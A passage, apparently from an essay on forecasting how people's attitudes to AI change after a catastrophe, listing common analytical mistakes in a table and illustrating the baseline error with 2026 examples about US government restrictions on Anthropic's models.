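| Reading fear of one technology as fear of all | The evidence concerns viruses or bombs, and AI appears only in the conclusion | Did anyone measure attitudes to a second technology? |
| Counting secrecy as safety | The safeguards are all guards, clearances and locked buildings | Who could cancel the project? |
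| Ignoring the pre-catastrophe baseline | The forecaster calls every later restriction a result of the disaster | What were officials already planning? |
| Inferring long-run attitudes from the first year | All the quotations date from the months after the disaster | What did the same people, or their successors, do ten years later? |

The first three mistakes usually make survivors look more cautious about AI than they would be. A mistake about the baseline can make them look either more or less cautious. If a deadly pandemic had begun in May 2026, many people would have thought it caused the American government's restrictions on Anthropic's models that June. If Hegseth had issued his memorandum after a war, it would have looked like proof that the war had made officials reckless.
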